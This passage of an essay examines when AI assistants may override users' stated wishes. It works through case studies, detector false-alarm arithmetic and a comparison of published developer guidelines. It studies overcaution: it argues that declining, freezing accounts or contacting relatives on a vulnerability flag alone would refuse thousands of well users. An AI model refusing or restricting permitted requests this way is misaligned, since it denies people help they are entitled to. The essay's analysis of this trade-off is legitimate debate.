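An assistant can also point to human help, such as a pharmacist, a relative or a crisis line. It can do this alongside any of the other responses, and shouldn't use it as a polite way to end a conversation. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, discusses a rule of always recommending professional help when people raise emotional topics. Anthropic fears that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person.

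How far down the list an AI system should go depends on how strong the evidence is that something is wrong with the wish, how bad and how permanent the result of following it would be, and how much the response would inconvenience or harm someone who turned out to be fine.

The assistant should tell the woman with the medicine label that the figure is the maximum for a whole day and ask whether her doctor has told her something different. If she insists on four times the daily limit without explanation, the assistant should decline to set the reminder and give her the number of a pharmacist or poisons service. The dose would be dangerous for anyone, so the assistant doesn't need a theory about her state of mind.

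The assistant should ask the manic user about the plan and suggest leaving the transfer until he has slept. In the meantime, it could offer to work on the business plan, which takes his idea seriously without spending any of his money. Because he left instructions while well, it can also remind him of 2023 and ring his sister. Without those instructions, it should ask him before contacting anyone. It may also decline to move everything tonight, but the case for declining is much weaker if its only evidence is the style of his messages.

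The case of the woman writing to her family is different because the assistant has contributed to the problem. It should stop taking sides, tell her that it has heard only her account and has often agreed with it, and suggest that she show the draft to someone who knows both her and her family. It could also suggest that she wait a week before sending the letter. But if she still wants to write it, the assistant should help, since she is an adult and may be right about her family. If she describes violence or threats, suggesting a delay could put her in danger, and the assistant should help her get away safely.

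The assistant should give the flyer his plan, and it doesn't need to tell him again that he could die. It might mention that wingsuit coaches normally expect around 200 ordinary skydives first, because that affects his schedule.

### The cost of false alarms

These recommendations assume that the assistant knows which user it is talking to. In practice, a developer would have to rely on some kind of detector, and severe vulnerability is rare. Take 300,000 conversations, of which 1,000 involve a severely vulnerable user, in line with the rate of about 1 in 300 that Sharma and colleagues reported. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

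| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 14,950 | 15,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 284,050 | 284,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 299,000 | 300,000 |

Only 900 of the 15,850 flagged users (5.7%) are vulnerable. The detector is quite good, but users who aren't vulnerable so heavily outnumber those who are that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. At 100 million conversations a day, it would wrongly flag about 5 million.

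The detector flags 16.6 people by mistake for each vulnerable user it correctly flags. Responding to a flag is therefore worthwhile only if, on average, it helps a vulnerable user more than 16.6 times as much as it harms someone flagged by mistake.

Adding a relevant fact or asking a short question is easy to justify, as long as the wording suits someone who is well. An AI system could ask any user "This would empty the account. Is that what you intend?", but "Are you having a manic episode?" would insult most of the people who saw it. Suggesting a delay is justified when the decision is large, hard to reverse and able to wait, because a user who is well can just say no. Mentioning a source of help is also defensible if the conversation gives some reason for it.

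Declining because of the flag alone is not defensible, since it would mean refusing nearly 15,000 people to stop 900, some of whom were asking for something harmless anyway. Ringing relatives or freezing accounts would be worse. An assistant may still decline when it has a reason other than the flag, as with the overdose, or when the user asked for the refusal in advance.

A second check could make the flags more accurate. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 810 vulnerable users and about 750 others would still be flagged, so just over half the flags would be right. But another language model reading the same transcript would probably make the same mistakes, such as flagging a healthy founder who writes excitedly at three in the morning.

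Limiting the check to requests with serious and lasting consequences helps more. If these make up one conversation in a hundred, and vulnerable users are no more or less likely to make them, the detector will wrongly flag about 150 people instead of 14,950, though the share of its flags that are correct stays at 5.7%.

For some requests, a designer can do without a detector. Consumers in the EU generally have 14 days to cancel an online purchase, whatever their state of mind when they made it. An assistant could hold any transfer of someone's entire savings for a day, unless the customer had switched the hold off well beforehand. This would also protect the 100 vulnerable users whom the detector missed, and the assistant would not have to tell anyone that they seemed unwell.

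### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules about when a model should depart from a user's stated wish, though neither claims that its models always follow them. Anthropic released its current constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. Its list of things Claude should attend to includes the user's immediate desires, deeper goals, right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", and long-term flourishing. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to fix it the user's way.

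Anthropic uses an idealised preference to judge reliance on Claude, which is acceptable when it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, so writing it for them is fine unless they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other support.

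Endorsement alone would not protect the woman writing to her family, but Anthropic also asks Claude to draw on what people have generally learned about being good for one another. It calls flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns corrosive, and paternalism and moralising disrespectful. These standards are closer to the norms of a good assistant, with some elements of an objective list, and they would count against her evenings with the assistant whatever she thought of them. The constitution therefore combines several accounts of wellbeing. That is reasonable for a company that doesn't want to rely on one theory, but Claude has to judge what to do when the accounts conflict.

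OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026, and the new version rests on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Another of the five is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

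OpenAI is wary of guessing at people's deeper wishes. As Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes the new text, a model that follows instructions word for word will fail in unforeseen situations, but one that secretly decides what you want deep down is paternalistic. ChatGPT may help someone think before sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction as the person's decision. When it acts as an agent, it must stay within limits such as an agreed travel budget, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. It can also use what it remembers about a person. In an example reported by Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it compares job offers using the user's earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, provided it shows the assumption and lets the user correct it.

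Of the accounts compared earlier, this is closest to serving the user's own view of their good, but it adds a firm rule about permission. In one example, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and then asks for a chocolate fondant. Clubic reports that the model should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user orders cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask at all. This seems right for desserts, but the manic user would also confirm the exception, so applying the same procedure to his savings would undo the instruction he left. The fondant example fits Mowshowitz's complaint in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

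In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an explanation that predates the revision, OpenAI committed to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This welcome promise addresses some of the worry about reliance, but someone still has to decide which hours with a chatbot are beneficial.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft rules that developers could add to such documents. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls its conclusions very tentative because the work took only a couple of days. It imagined people asking for advice, wrote the answers an AI should give, and compared them with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These assistants often went straight into detailed analysis when they should have asked whether the person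 was deciding in the right way.

Under the draft, the higher the stakes, the more readily an assistant would question how someone is making a decision. It might ask whether they need to decide quickly or alone, and mention biases that anyone in their position might have. It would state any disagreement openly and briefly. Unless helping would break its rules against causing harm, it would then help anyway, because "it's their decision, not yours". In one example, an executive deciding how to divide computing power between teams rejects the assistant's case for giving more to safety research. The assistant states its disagreement once more and then helps him explain the small allocation honestly.

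The draft mostly describes how a good advisor behaves and doesn't define what is good for the user. It does suggest that the assistant can decide whether to challenge how a user sees a decision by asking if the user would thank it, now or in hindsight. This test again relies on later endorsement, but it only determines whether the assistant raises a point, so a mistake does little damage. The larger gap is that Forethought's examples concern busy professionals who are presumably well. If the assistant treated the manic user's choice as "their decision", it would voice its doubts and then move the money, unless its harm rules stopped it.

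### Who sets the standard

All of these texts leave words like "flourishing", "beneficial" and "harm" undefined. Users have the best claim to define them, because they know most about their own lives and have to live with the result. But it is hard to decide when to ask, since a manic user would redefine what is good for him while still manic. Important settings should therefore be easy to change, except during a crisis, when changes should take effect slowly.

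Providers currently set the standard, if only through defaults that few people change. OpenAI argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason for restraint, but the company can't completely avoid making such judgments. It reports that anyone on its staff can propose changes to the Model Spec, that dozens of them have written parts of it, and that it has made many changes after public feedback. According to Anthropic's constitution, Amanda Askell wrote most of its text. Thoughtful employees may well write better rules than a committee would, but users didn't choose those employees, and their employers earn more when people use the product more.

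If a business that builds on Claude tells it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, Anthropic wants Claude to follow that instruction, since the business could have a legitimate reason for it. So the same distressed user might get a sympathetic conversation in one app and a change of subject in another.

A public body would be more accountable, and some critics want developers to borrow its standards. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic anchor its undefined ethical terms in human rights law. This would give outsiders a firmer standard to hold the company to. It wouldn't settle the case of the manic user, because the UN committee and the defenders of capacity law disagree about how people like him should be treated. Berlin's fear was also of governments, which have a bad record of deciding which wishes are healthy.

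Public bodies are better suited to deciding how far a provider may depart from a user's stated wish than to deciding what is good for people. A regulator could specify what evidence justifies holding a payment, how long the hold may last, when an assistant may contact a third party, and how a user can appeal. It could also make providers publish how often they wrongly flag users. It could do all this without judging whether activities such as wingsuit flying are good for people. Children are an exception, since most people accept that adults should decide more of what is good for them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and a legislature could reasonably require every provider to do the same.

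Within those limits, users should supply the content, including through instructions they write when they are well. For the many users who never write any, a provider should choose the default whose mistakes they can most easily notice and correct, which will usually be to ask a question.
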